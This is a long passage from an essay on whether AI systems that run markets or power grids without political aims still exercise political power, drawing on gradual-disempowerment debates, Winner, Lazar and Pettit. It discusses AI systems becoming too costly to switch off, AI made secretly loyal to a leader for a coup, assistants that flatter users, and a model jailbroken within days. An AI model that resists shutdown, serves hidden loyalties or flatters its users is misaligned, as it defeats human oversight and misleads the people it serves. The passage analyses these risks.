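Davidson accepts that most people could lose power this way, but he thinks that power would pass to other people. He asks how the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would also end up powerless if their AI systems really served them. He guesses that this outcome is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He made this guess after a couple of days with the paper, in notes he called very rough, so it deserves little weight compared with his question about who ends up with the money.

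Jan Kulveit replied in the comments that owning shares may not protect people when technology keeps changing which assets matter. His co-author David Duvenaud made a similar point in an interview with Robert Wiblin, noting that English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. Someone answering on Kulveit's behalf added that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way in 2025 to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. These are good reasons to expect many present owners to lose their position, but they don't show that humans as a whole would lose theirs, because the wealth the aristocrats missed out on went to other people.

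Kulveit's stronger reply is that people can keep formal power after losing real power. Britain's tax authority collects money in the King's name, as its predecessors have since about the thirteenth century, but the King now has almost no say over how the government spends it. Human owners might likewise hold title to the 940 units while automated companies decide what to do with them. Another commenter objected that the English history looks more like a series of violent takeovers than a gradual drift, since Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and James II lost his throne when he defied Parliament.

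Who holds the 940 units may matter little to Alder's workers, since they own no shares either way. It matters more to the question of whether society can change without political motives, because a small group of owners who wanted to keep their position would have such motives even if none of their machines did.

### Whether votes and redistribution would be enough

*How to Count AIs* (2026), which defends a kind of corporation for AI agents called the A-corp, responds to the fear of disempowerment. It argues that somebody will receive the returns from automation, so governments can redistribute them, especially to people who lose their jobs. It also argues that people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI.

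Participants in this debate disagree about whether governments will still have reasons to do what voters want, though none disputes that people will keep the right to vote for some time. The paper on token taxes, which are taxes on the use of AI models, concludes that legislatures should pass such taxes early, before they lose the incentive to. Davidson suggests that the state could go further and give everyone money from AI taxes, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. Households would then have an income that did not depend on a new government decision every year. A later legislature could still repeal the scheme, but it would have to take people's property, which is usually harder than cutting a benefit.

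People can hand over decisions without losing control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that they do so all the time while keeping ways to change the goals, the rules and who is in charge. By its definition, permanent disempowerment requires losing both meaningful influence and every realistic means of regaining it. A 6% share of income would not meet that standard if voters could still raise taxes on the rest. Whether the standard was met would be less clear if removing AI from markets and infrastructure would risk a collapse, as *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) expects it eventually will.

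### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) argues that the scenario treats people as too passive. He objects that it includes feedback loops that make matters worse but leaves out those that slow the process down. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička notes that the workers AI threatens are often highly skilled and may be better placed to organise than earlier machine-breakers. He also expects countries to diverge, since the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions.

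Jedlička's historical cases are not very encouraging for resisters, and he concedes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. He also imagines people whose jobs depend on the AI industry forming a bloc to defend it against those it has displaced. His criticism therefore makes a smooth, quiet decline in human influence less plausible, but it does not show who would win.

Kulveit and colleagues have partial answers. If some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the strongest economies may be those where citizens have least influence, much as in Critch's third story. The strength of this pressure depends on how much output a country loses by keeping people in charge of important decisions. A country could easily accept a loss of 1%, but if it lost half, it would soon be much weaker than its neighbours. Neither Kulveit and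 colleagues nor their critics estimate the loss.

### Whether honest assistants would help

Davidson argues that truthful AI, if developers can build it, might help people resist losing influence, because leaders and citizens could ask it where current policies lead. Davidson also argues that a slow process would leave time to act on the answer, and that only a few governments and companies would have to agree on a remedy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, instead expects people to keep granting AI more power voluntarily, even if each system served its user and developer.

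Part of the dispute is over whom an aligned system would serve. Kulveit argues that if a government's AI systems serve the state as an institution, its officials may end up approving decisions that they did not make, and that if the systems serve the president personally, a republic has become something close to a dictatorship. Davidson asks why officials in the first case would not notice this and change the systems' goals.

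Davidson also tried to build the best case against his own view. People may prefer assistants that flatter them and their political side, so companies may sell those and stop offering ones that give unwelcome warnings. He found this argument more convincing than he had expected but still thought the outcome unlikely, partly because the companies' own staff would want truthful systems. Christiano's distinction suggests taking the argument seriously, because a company can measure whether a user comes back tomorrow more easily than whether the advice was good for them.

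An Alder worker whose assistant correctly predicts that the plant will close still can't make the utility keep it open. So Davidson's argument works best for people who already have power and only need to learn how they might lose it.

### What the evidence shows so far

Labour's share of income is the most direct test of the economic argument. It stayed near 60% while electricity, assembly lines and computers transformed work, which counts against the idea that automation always reduces it. By 1961, the economist Nicholas Kaldor had listed the share's stability among the basic facts of economic growth. But the figure in *Gradual Disempowerment* predates the AI agents of 2025 and 2026, so it doesn't measure their effect on wages.

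Steady wages would not yet refute the argument either, because in a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues include, wages rise at first as automation spreads and then collapse before it is complete. A sustained fall in labour's share of income would be better evidence, though it could have other causes and would not show whether people or machines were deciding how to use the rest. The paper therefore proposes separately tracking AI's share of GDP, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and what fraction of major corporate decisions they make.

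There is little evidence on delegated decisions. Kulveit and colleagues judged in early 2025 that people had delegated only a few economic decisions to algorithms, mostly in product recommendation, trading and logistics. Verdantix's finding about utilities is consistent with this.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines how people use language models for signs of disempowerment. It counts only some cases of following an assistant's advice, based partly on whether the advice leaves someone with a distorted picture of reality or value judgements that are not really their own. According to the paper, the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe is more permanent and structural than anything that happens in a single conversation. The paper also predicts that most people will face competition from colleagues who use AI before they face it from AI agents working alone. In Alder's region,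 an engineer with a good assistant would do the work of five at that stage, and a person could still decide to keep the old plant on.

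## The view that controlling markets or infrastructure is political in itself

An engineer who keeps the old plant running to benefit Alder makes a million other people pay for it. On the view that controlling a grid is political in itself, she exercises authority over them even if she has no opinion about who should govern the region. The same would be true of an AI system that replaced her.

The view owes a lot to Winner's (1980) essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, which defined politics as arrangements of power and authority among people, plus what people do within those arrangements. This definition doesn't require anyone to want a political result. Winner accepted that social and economic forces shape technology, but he criticized scholars who stop once they have found the powerful people behind a machine, as though the machine itself made no difference.

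The essay claims that the design of a machine can settle a dispute in a community, much as a law might. It also claims that some technologies require, or at least strongly favour, particular relations of authority.

A Chicago factory illustrates the claim about disputes. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II spent an estimated $500,000 on largely untested moulding machines for his reaper plant. He bought them to break the union, not to save money. Unskilled men could run the machines, so he no longer needed the skilled moulders who had organised the union. The machines produced worse castings at a higher cost than the old method, and McCormick abandoned them after three years, by which time he had broken the union.

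### The bridges over Long Island

Winner's most famous example is the roughly two hundred low bridges over the parkways of Long Island. Some have as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb, too low for buses, which were twelve feet tall. Robert Moses, who controlled much of New York's public building from the 1920s to the 1970s, had them built that way. According to Winner, he wanted to keep poor and Black New Yorkers, who usually travelled by public transport, off his parkways and away from his park at Jones Beach. If so, his motive was political, and the bridges would go on excluding people long after his death.

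Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, traced the story to Robert Caro's biography of Moses. Caro relied on interviews with an engineer who had worked for Moses and a regional planner who, almost half a century after the event, described measuring a bridge with a yardstick and guessing why it was so low. Joerges points out that the rules kept buses and lorries off parkways throughout the United States, with one exception near Washington, so Moses could hardly have let buses in. Black New Yorkers could also reach Long Island's beaches by other routes.

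Buses did run to Jones Beach. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, describes a 1937 timetable with several daily routes there from Flushing, in Queens. The institute also says that most of the people whom low bridges would have kept out at the time were working-class whites, which fits Winner's charge of class bias better than his charge of racial prejudice. The sociologists Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper printed a bus timetable in 1999. According to a message on the mailing list of SIGCIS, a group of historians of computing, Woolgar and Cooper had considered publishing the timetable alone, as the shortest definitive refutation ever.

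Later measurements give Winner's argument a little support. Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News* reports that the historian Thomas Campanella compared the 20 original bridges and overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on other parkways of the period, and found that Moses's were substantially lower. In Newsday's *Biden plan engenders debate over infrastructure and racism*, Campanella said that Moses was otherwise trying to copy the scenic parkways of nearby Westchester County. The low bridges were therefore unusual, even though banning buses from parkways was normal. Their height does not prove prejudice, but a man who wanted to keep buses out for good would have had reason to build low bridges as well as ban buses, because a ban is easier to repeal than two hundred bridges are to raise.

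Winner kept the story in his preface to a second edition, reposted as *A Baleia e o Reator (prefácio segunda edição)*. He again credits it to the planner and to Caro, but he places the bridges over the Long Island Expressway, which is a different road.

The bridges are therefore weak evidence that Moses designed them out of prejudice. But Joerges concedes in a footnote that Winner's most important examples do not depend on anyone's intentions. His own alternative also supports the view that control is political. He thinks a structure's power comes from the rules about who may use it and the people entitled to make those rules, and hardly ever from its shape. If Alder's utility cancelled its software contract, the program would control nothing, so Joerges's argument shifts attention from the program to the people who authorised it.

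### The tomato harvester

Starting in the late 1940s, researchers at the University of California developed a machine that cuts tomato plants from the ground and shakes the fruit loose. Breeders produced tougher, less tasty tomatoes that could survive it. The harvester cut costs by about five to seven dollars a ton, but each one cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use it profitably. According to Winner, the number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while output rose substantially. By the late 1970s the machine had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs.

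Winner found no plot behind this. William Friedland and Amy Barton, who studied the controversy, concluded that the developers of the machine and the tomato had no wish to concentrate the industry. Winner argued that agricultural colleges had favoured large farms for decades, so their research regularly produced things that large farms could use. In such cases, he wrote, "the technological deck has been stacked long in advance". Ordinary politics also played a part. At the end of 1964 the United States ended the bracero programme, which had brought in Mexican farmworkers, and this gave growers who had lost that labour a new reason to buy harvesters.

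The harvester is better evidence than the bridges that political effects can be large even when nobody wants them. It resembles the case of Alder, where nobody disliked the town but a saving of $15 per megawatt-hour emptied it.

Winner does not think a lack of intent settles the matter. The design of buses, pavements and plumbing kept many disabled Americans out of public life, mostly because designers had never considered disabled people. Once disabled people organised and pointed this out in the 1970s, he argued, justice required a remedy whatever the designers had meant. Likewise, once the council writes to complain about the town's decline, Alder's utility can no longer use its failure to foresee that decline as an excuse.

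### Technologies that need someone in charge

Winner thought his other claim, that some technologies require a particular kind of authority, was harder to argue and more important. He quotes the environmentalist Denis Hayes, who suspected that only a totalitarian state could safely rely on nuclear power as its main source of energy. France has since remained a democracy while generating most of its electricity from reactors for decades, so Hayes overstated the claim.

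Joerges notes that Winner distinguished strict requirements from mere compatibility, and relations inside a technology's operation from those in the society around it. On a power grid, for example, supply and demand must match almost continuously, so someone must be able to order plants to raise or lower output immediately. This requirement is strict inside the grid but places few demands on the surrounding society, since democracies and dictatorships both run large grids. But if a utility builds a grid that needs decisions faster than any operator can follow, it has also decided that software will make them.

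Smaller design choices can matter as much as the decision to adopt a technology. Winner cites the historian David Noble, who compared two systems for automating machine tools. They used similar parts, but the choice between them affected how much power managers had over workers on the shop floor. Similarly, a dispatch system that finds the cheapest schedule could let the regulator enter a minimum-hours rule directly, or it could accept new constraints only from the utility's staff, in which case the regulator would have to ask them to add the rule.

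### What would justify the power

None of this shows that anyone wronged Alder. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) presents an argument about when power exercised through software needs to be justified. Automatic authorities are automated systems that people use to exercise power over others by largely determining what they may know, what they may have and what their options are.

Lazar thinks such power faces three objections even when it does good. It can limit people's freedom. It puts them in an unequal relationship with whoever holds it, because the utility can change life in Alder while Alder has very little power over the utility. It also takes decisions about shared life away from the people who share it. Good results may outweigh these objections without answering them. To answer them, the holder of power must use it for acceptable ends, follow fair procedures, and have the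 authority to use it at all. Lazar calls these the "what", "how" and "who" standards.

Lazar's example of a failure to meet the last standard is contact tracing during the Covid pandemic. Health authorities wanted phone apps that would record who had been near an infected person. The apps needed Bluetooth software from Apple and Google to work properly, and the two companies chose a design that protected privacy but could not support tracing by human staff. Lazar objects that public health authorities in a democracy should have made that choice, even if the companies struck the right balance.

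Judged this way, Alder's dispatcher does fairly well on ends, since it saves customers $13 million a year. Its record on procedure is mixed. It treats like cases alike, and its reason, that $35 is less than $50, is easy to understand, but nobody in Alder had a chance to object before the plant closed. It does worst on authority, because the utility alone decided that only cost mattered.

Two further points make the procedural standard more demanding. In *Comments on Seth Lazar's 'Algorithmic Governance and Political Philosophy'*, Jørgensen (2023) draws from Lazar's work the idea that choices made in designing such a system are themselves acts of governing, so the limits on good government apply to them too. Lazar also holds that people must be able to know about governing power and challenge it. MINT Lab warns in *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political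 Philosophy*, a notice of his paper on the subject, that opaque software may make this impossible. A real schedule for hundreds of plants may not be as easy to explain as the two-plant example.

### Government without a state

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson makes a related argument about employers in *Private Government* (2017). She holds that government exists wherever some people can give others orders and punish them for disobeying, and that a government is private when it treats its decisions as none of its subjects' business. By this standard, many workplaces are private dictatorships. Anderson compares the common reply that workers can quit to saying that Mussolini was not a dictator because Italians could emigrate.

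Her argument applies most directly to AI systems that manage people, such as software that sets warehouse workers' targets and recommends dismissing those who miss them. The argument fits Alder less well. The dispatcher sends orders to power plants, whose owners would probably face a penalty for ignoring them, but it never gives the plant's workers orders. They lose their jobs because the region no longer needs what they make. The system has power over them only if one accepts Lazar's broader idea that changing someone's prospects or options can be enough.

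### A kind master

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit gave the standard argument against the view that a well-meaning system, or one indifferent to people, would be safe to depend on. He argued that people suffer domination when someone can interfere in their choices at will, even if that person never does. A slave with a kind master may live for years without an unwelcome order but is still unfree, because every good day depends on the master remaining kind.

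In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Robert Sparrow applies this view to a superintelligent AI that wants people to flourish. Such a system could interfere in their lives whenever it judged best. Its goodwill would make harmful interference unlikely, but people could not stop the system from interfering. So even if engineers gave AI good goals, people could live as they chose only as long as the AI allowed it.

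An AI system's indifference to politics would help even less than goodwill. A dispatcher with no political aims could still cut off a district if its objective or data changed, and the district would have no more say than before. Lazar opens his chapter with the philosopher John Dewey's remark that a tool can become a master "not because it has a will but because man has not".

If the complaint about Alder is domination, Pettit's argument awkwardly implies that the domination began long before the software arrived. The engineers who kept the old plant running were kind masters, since the town's survival depended on their habits and nobody had given it a right to have them continue.

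It is also unclear whether software can dominate anyone. Pettit sees domination as a relation between agents, and a program that always picks the cheapest schedule has no discretion to treat people kindly or cruelly. It might even leave Alder less exposed to somebody's whim than the engineers did. But the utility can rewrite the program's objective whenever it likes, so the discretion has moved from the engineers to the utility's management. Sparrow's argument applies fully only when no one can rewrite the objective or switch the system off, as might happen with an AI that owned the plants.

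### Whether the politics belongs to the owners

Perhaps talk of political machines is just an indirect way of talking about their owners. In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2024) largely agrees about present systems. He studies software that connects people to one another, such as search engines and online marketplaces, and says that when such software has power over its users, it generally gives that power to whoever designed or deployed it. One of his examples is Aladdin, the investment company BlackRock's platform for trading and managing risk, which he says manages tens of trillions of dollars of assets. Such software often affects society in ways its designers didn't intend, but Lazar still considers the power theirs.

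Designers can exercise this power through choices that look technical. Several American courts used a program called COMPAS to predict whether defendants would reoffend. A fair prediction can be defined in different ways, and the company behind COMPAS had to favour one. Lazar notes that its chief executive could therefore influence thousands of cases across many jurisdictions, which previously required going through legislatures and courts. Setting the weights in a load-shedding rule is a similar choice, because they determine whose electricity goes off first.

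Owners can also have plainly political motives. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that seizing a country has so far required many people to cooperate, and that AI could remove this need. It warns that developers could make AI systems loyal to a particular leader, openly or in secret, and that a small group could have sole access to the most capable systems. A system with no political aims would be useful in such a plot, because it would lack the political reasons a soldier might have to refuse an order. Even owners who plot nothing may get their way, since the political scientist Charles Lindblom and the sociologist Fred Block argued that governments defer to those who control investment.

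But power belongs to the owners only as long as they can control the system. Lazar's rough test is that the system itself has power if it can substantially affect people, could have acted otherwise, and is not effectively controlled by anyone else. He thinks systems that learn their own rules and work too fast for supervision may already qualify, and he counts chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude as fairly clear cases. Others may disagree about chatbots, since their developers can retrain or withdraw them. Owners could also use the test to evade responsibility. A utility could excuse itself by saying that its software decides too quickly for anyone to supervise, even though the utility chose to give up supervision.

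### When refusing a customer becomes regulation

A similar question about motive and effect already arises with banks. In March 2018 Citigroup told retailers that, to use its services, they must place restrictions on gun sales to buyers under 21 and refuse anyone who had not passed a background check. These conditions were stricter than federal law. In *Private Policies and Public Power* (2020), Brian Knight and Trace Mitchell argue that banks act as regulators when they use access to finance in this way. They also argue that banks are not ordinary private firms, because the state gives them privileges and limits competition against them.

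If motive decides what counts as regulation, Citigroup was regulating, but a bank that refuses gun shops because they often default is not. A lending model that predicted only repayment could then close every gun shop in a state without regulating any of them. A bank with a political aim could also conceal it by choosing data that led such a model to reject the same shops. If effect decides, both refusals count as regulation because the shop gets no loan in either case, but so does refusing a loan to someone with no income.

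Given the point about privilege, one test is whether a refused customer can go elsewhere. A shop turned down by one of fifty lenders can try another. If most lenders use the same model, or the law makes it hard to start a bank, a refusal works much like a ban, whatever the reason for it. A utility with a legal monopoly over a region's wires is in a stronger position than any bank, so by this test its dispatch rule is close to regulation.

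A lender's motive still affects what borrowers can do about a refusal. A bank that wants to end certain gun sales may tighten its terms until they stop, but a model that assesses only default risk will lend to a gun shop again as soon as the shop's accounts improve. Borrowers can therefore satisfy the model without changing what they sell, if they can find out what it measures.

### Whether the word still excludes anything

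California Rural Legal Assistance, representing farmworkers and others, sued the University of California over its harvester research. It said the university was spending taxes to benefit a handful of private interests. The university replied, according to Winner, that accepting this "would require elimination of all research with any potential practical application". The reply is a good objection to the whole view. Almost anything that happens in an economy makes some people better off than others, and if all of it is political, we learn nothing about a power grid by calling it political.

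Separating effect from authority answers much of the objection.

| Case | Political motive | Political effect | Political authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mild winter cuts heating bills | No | Yes | No |
| A new bakery takes an old one's customers | No | Slight | No |
| Farms buy tomato harvesters | No | Yes | No |
| A public university chooses which farm research to fund | Possibly | Yes | Yes |
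| Citigroup sets terms for gun retailers | Yes | Yes | Depends on the alternatives |
| The utility tells its system to minimise cost | No | Yes | Yes |

A baker can put a rival out of business without having authority over anyone, because customers decide where to buy bread. Similarly, the farms that bought harvesters had no authority over the farms that went out of business. The university did exercise authority when it decided how to spend public money, and the lawsuit was about that decision. Winner moves quickly from the machine's effects to the power behind it, and the objection is fair when applied to that step.

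A decision can be political and still be acceptable. Legislatures pass budgets every year that leave some people worse off, and this isn't usually seen as a reason to stop passing budgets. Likewise, the university could have listened to small farmers and farmworkers and then continued its research.

One hard case is a supermarket chain that buys most of a region's milk. It has no legal power over dairy farmers, but many of them cannot sell to anyone else. Lazar would ask how strongly the chain can affect each farmer, how much of the farmer's life it affects, and how many farmers depend on it. These are matters of degree, so anyone who defends the view has to accept that some control over markets is only slightly political.

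### What the disagreement is really about

The disagreement with the view that ordinary goals suffice is partly about words. One side says the dispatcher changed Alder without acting politically, and the other says dispatch was already political. Both accept that the dispatcher had no political motive and that its decisions had a political effect. The claim about authority also doesn't help predict how much a society will change, since a utility might have no right to make its decisions and still leave every town unchanged.

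The two objections differ once the utility tries to fix the problem. Suppose it adds Alder's jobs to the system's objective, and the old plant stays open at a cost of $13 million a year. That should satisfy anyone who thought the problem was an incomplete objective. But the utility is now charging a million customers $13 each a year, without asking them, to protect two hundred jobs, or $65,000 a job. Those who object to the utility's authority would object as much as before, now on behalf of the customers.

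Consent is hard to get on a shared grid because individual customers cannot choose their own dispatch rule. They could vote on one, directly or through a regulator, but Alder would lose that vote by a huge margin. A right to contest the rule would help the town more. To use it, the council would need to know what the system was minimising and make its case, before the plant closed, to someone with the power to order a change. No one could hold a hearing for every hour of the year, so the council would have to contest the objective and its limits rather than the hourly schedule. The utility would be responsible for justifying the rule, since the software's supplier did not choose what to leave out of it.

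Writers on gradual disempowerment want much the same protections, but because they fear people will lose the ability to correct bad outcomes. On Lazar's or Sparrow's account, people have a complaint even if the outcomes are excellent and stay that way. Many people will find this too demanding. They may think accountability matters only because unaccountable rulers tend to rule badly, and that a machine with a good enough record would not need to be accountable.

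That disagreement affects how much a society should pay to give people a say in such decisions. Each month that a hearing delays the switch to the Birch plant costs the region about $1.1 million. Someone who values accountability only for its results would want to know how often hearings improve decisions. In Pettit's view, the town would be entitled to a hearing even if hearings rarely improved decisions.

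## The view that control without political support would not last

Sceptics argue that a system with no interest in politics would keep its position only as long as the authorities allowed. The dispatch system could close Alder's plant only because other people let it. The utility runs the grid under a licence, courts enforce its contracts with plant owners, and the police would remove anyone who seized the control room. Even a system that owned power plants would depend on officials to uphold its property rights.

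The argument that control would not last without political support is strongest for the least political systems. An AI dispatcher that treats every new rule as one more constraint won't resist a regulator's order to switch it off. A system that did resist might last longer, but only by engaging in politics.

### Capability without power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, which they define as the ability to modify its environment. For example, a chess program can beat every human player without being able to change anything outside the game.

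In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, people would lose control of AI in two steps. AI systems would first gain power as they became more capable, then act against human interests. People who worry about superintelligence tend to think nobody can prevent the first step, so they try to give powerful systems good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable systems from becoming that powerful.

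Narayanan and Kapoor expect ordinary caution to screen out many harmful systems. A system has to prove itself on minor tasks before an organisation trusts it with important ones, and a robot that stole paperclips because someone had asked it to fetch them quickly would fail early. Such caution would be less effective in Alder, because the dispatcher does exactly what the utility asked and so would pass every trial, and the people it harms don't run the trials. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably accept this, since they think that if AI is a normal technology, job losses and concentrated power, which result from people using AI for their own ends, matter far more than runaway machines.

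They also list controls that engineers already use on other software. Auditors can test a system periodically, and automatic circuit breakers can stop it when it crosses a safety limit. Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets access only to what its task requires, so a dispatch program could change a plant's output but not buy the land under it. They doubt that having a person approve every decision would work well, because that person tends to start approving decisions without checking them, or the company loses business to a less careful rival.

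Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), adds that many limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, so a system could not remove them by improving its own design. An AI dispatcher that became ten times more capable would still need the utility's contract. But the guide says these limits "are (and should be)" external and calls the whole view as much a prescription as a prediction, so the limits hold only if people choose to maintain them.

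Narayanan still defended the position in October 2026, in the Ezra Klein Show episode *Intelligence Isn't Power*. A critical reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that the effects of AI may be gradual only at first. The original essay also leaves out military AI, a large omission in an argument about who can overrule whom.

### Why a system might prefer to trade

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett reaches a similar conclusion by asking what would be useful to an AI system with unusual goals. People want food and housing, and most get them without stealing because trade and compromise are usually easier and safer. Barnett thinks the same would normally be true of AI. When humans pursue resources, both sides mostly benefit, so anyone who expects AI systems to be predatory has to explain why this would change.

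He doesn't assume that the systems would be kind. In his view, law exists because people's goals conflict, and it lets them pursue those goals without hurting one another. Bales's doubts about force support the same conclusion.

An AI system that achieves its aims through contracts needs courts to enforce them, which supports the view that its control would not last without political support. But everything that happened to Alder was lawful, so a system can empty a town without breaking the law. It could also lawfully lobby and file lawsuits.

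Barnett's argument also requires the law to keep up with AI systems cleverer than the people who enforce it. He expects it could, because AI would become part of the legal system, much as genetically engineered people might become unusually clever judges and police officers. That may be right, but society would then rely on AI systems for some of the enforcement meant to restrain AI systems.

### What the law allows

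Most of the relevant legal powers apply to an activity, whatever software carries it out. A company needs permission to run taxis or take deposits, and an authority can withdraw that permission, as California did with the self-driving taxi company Cruise in 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor say losing its licence was a big part of why Cruise fell behind its rival Waymo.

Governments have especially strong powers over electricity. Section 202(c) of the US Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order power plants to run in an emergency. In May 2025, about a week before a Michigan coal plant was due to close, the Department of Energy used this power to keep it open, as Alder's council would have wanted. Governments can also cap prices. In 2022 the European Union temporarily limited what wind, nuclear and some other low-cost generators could earn to €180 per megawatt-hour, and a generator with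 a better bidding program could not lawfully have kept more. In financial markets, exchanges halt trading after sharp price moves, under rules that regulators tightened after a sudden crash in 2010.

EU law also regulates automated decisions directly. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions made by software alone. This could help someone refused a loan, but not a town, because only individuals have this right. Under the AI Act, national authorities can order a company to correct or withdraw an AI system that endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act also requires that a person be able to oversee and stop any system it classes as high-risk, but the EU has postponed this requirement to December 2027 at the earliest. High-risk systems include most credit scoring of individuals and safety components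 in the electricity supply, though a program that only minimises cost might not count as a safety component.

The United States had no comparable general statute in late 2026. No general federal rule required a person to approve an AI system's decisions or a company to get a licence before deploying such a system. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #191*, the AI company Anthropic had been promoting a draft bill in Congress that resembled the proposed FRONTIER Act but was weaker. A later post, *AI #197*, describes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still setting out what a law should include.

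Even so, officials can apply older laws to AI quickly. Anthropic released its Fable model on 9 June 2026. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, Schneier describes how the US government used its export-control powers three days later to bar foreign nationals from using it. The company could not tell foreigners from Americans, so it shut off access for everyone. Schneier thought this would not help, because the capabilities of AI models in general were growing, not just Fable's.

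Cruise and Fable were both easy to do without. San Francisco had other taxis, and few businesses had probably come to rely on Fable, which was three days old.

### The Texas pause

Texas used the power to refuse a connection on a much larger scale. By August 2026, data centres and other large users had asked to draw 474 gigawatts from the state's main grid, more than five times the grid's record demand. About 90% of the requests came from data centres. *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (Texas Public Radio, 2026) reports that on 3 August Governor Greg Abbott told state regulators to audit the new projects and connect none of them until the audit was finished. ERCOT, the grid operator, postponed its first group study of large users and stopped approving data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more to start drawing power.

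The threat made companies more likely to respond to surveys. The state's utility commission had previously asked 377 data centre firms about their water and power use, and only 28 (about 7%) replied, according to Jacobs's *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects to scrutinize power*. With connections at stake, companies responded to a survey of more than 250 questions for 95% of the audited projects, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

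But the pause might not cover about 50 counties outside ERCOT's region, or data centres that generate all their own power on site, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026). *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase Project* (Kern, 2026) mentions a Chevron plant that will supply Microsoft without using the grid. A company that owns its power plant can avoid this form of control, though it still needs permits.

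In September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres until the audit was over. According to a report by two campaign groups, cited by Kern, the agency mailed preliminary approvals within days for three gas-fired projects meant to supply data centres. Abbott's press secretary replied that no permits had been approved. The agency resumed normal reviews on 16 November, more than three weeks before ERCOT's findings were due, and one of the first permits apparently went to SpaceX for a $24 billion project. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign that the grid pause had ended by 28 November.

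Critics had doubted from the start that Abbott meant to slow the industry down. The state's agriculture commissioner, Sid Miller, called the order "all hat and no cattle". Gina Hinojosa, Abbott's opponent in the November election, said it was too little, too late. She had promised an immediate moratorium until legislators could write stricter rules, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. She won, so the companies that had satisfied Abbott now had to deal with her.

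This is good evidence that large investors in infrastructure need political support, but weaker evidence about AI systems that already control infrastructure. The companies wanted to use the Texas grid, not run it, and the pause applied to projects that no household yet relied on, so it didn't cut off anyone's power. Texas can go further than a pause. Kern notes that a 2025 law, Senate Bill 6, makes large new users accept disconnection in an emergency. But that law also applies to customers, and disconnecting a customer is much easier than shutting off the system that supplies every customer.

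### When switching off costs too much

An authority might keep all these powers and still be unable to use them without causing unacceptable harm. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes how companies could bring this about by handing more and more work to AI because each step saves time or money, as in the accounts of gradual disempowerment. Work speeds up until people need more AI just to keep pace, and they lose the skills they would need to take over again. Switching the AI off would then do more and more damage, until no government would be willing to do it. Governments have rescued failing banks for a similar reason.

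The paper doesn't estimate that cost, and its main comparison partly undermines its argument. It says that people cannot shut off a power grid without immense costs. That's true, but governments have depended on electricity for a century and still regulate the companies that supply it, because they can change the rules, the prices or the management while the power stays on. The argument therefore depends on whether they could also replace an AI controller while the service continued.

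The regulator in Alder's region might be able to dismiss any particular system by switching to a competitor's software, much as a city can change its bus operator. The regulator could not do without AI altogether, but it would have real power over each supplier. Switching would help less if the competing programs all minimised cost in the same way, because the town would get the same result from each of them.

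Governments' ability to use force also leaves open whether an AI system's control would last. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states could sabotage a rival's AI project fairly easily, through anything from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Governments could presumably do the same to a system at home, but they would hesitate because they would depend on the markets or infrastructure it controlled.

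### What would decide between the two sides

Whether people can still do the work by hand matters most. Suppose the engineers in Alder's region have not run the grid manually for ten years, and the regulator sees one chance in ten that switching the software off would cause a two-day blackout. If customers lose $10,000 for every megawatt-hour they go without, the blackout would cost $480 million. The expected cost of switching off is therefore $48 million, nearly four years' worth of the software's savings. Regular drills that cut the chance to one in a hundred would reduce this to $4.8 million. The regulator's legal powers would be the same, but the utility would have much more reason to take a threat to switch the software off seriously after the drills. A written emergency plan that nobody has practised would not have this effect.

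How long withdrawal takes also matters, because an order to restore Alder's old schedule would achieve nothing once the plant was gone. Even if sceptics are right that the authorities would eventually remove the system, it could reshape society first, and a few years of control may have effects that last for decades.

Officials also have to notice the problem while they can still fix it. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport with social media. When a self-driving car hits someone, people can usually tell which product failed, and the company's reputation suffers immediately. Researchers still disagree about how social media feeds have affected society, and regulators have been slow to act. A grid failure is like the car crash, but a town's slow decline is more like the effect of the feeds, because the owner of a closing plant can blame fuel prices, competition or the software, and may be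 partly right each time.

The Texas audit suggests that officials can get information when they have something to withhold. The public is in a weaker position. KEDT reported in early December that only six of more than 400 projects had indicated they would let ERCOT publish their individual answers.

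## What automated decisions in electricity grids show

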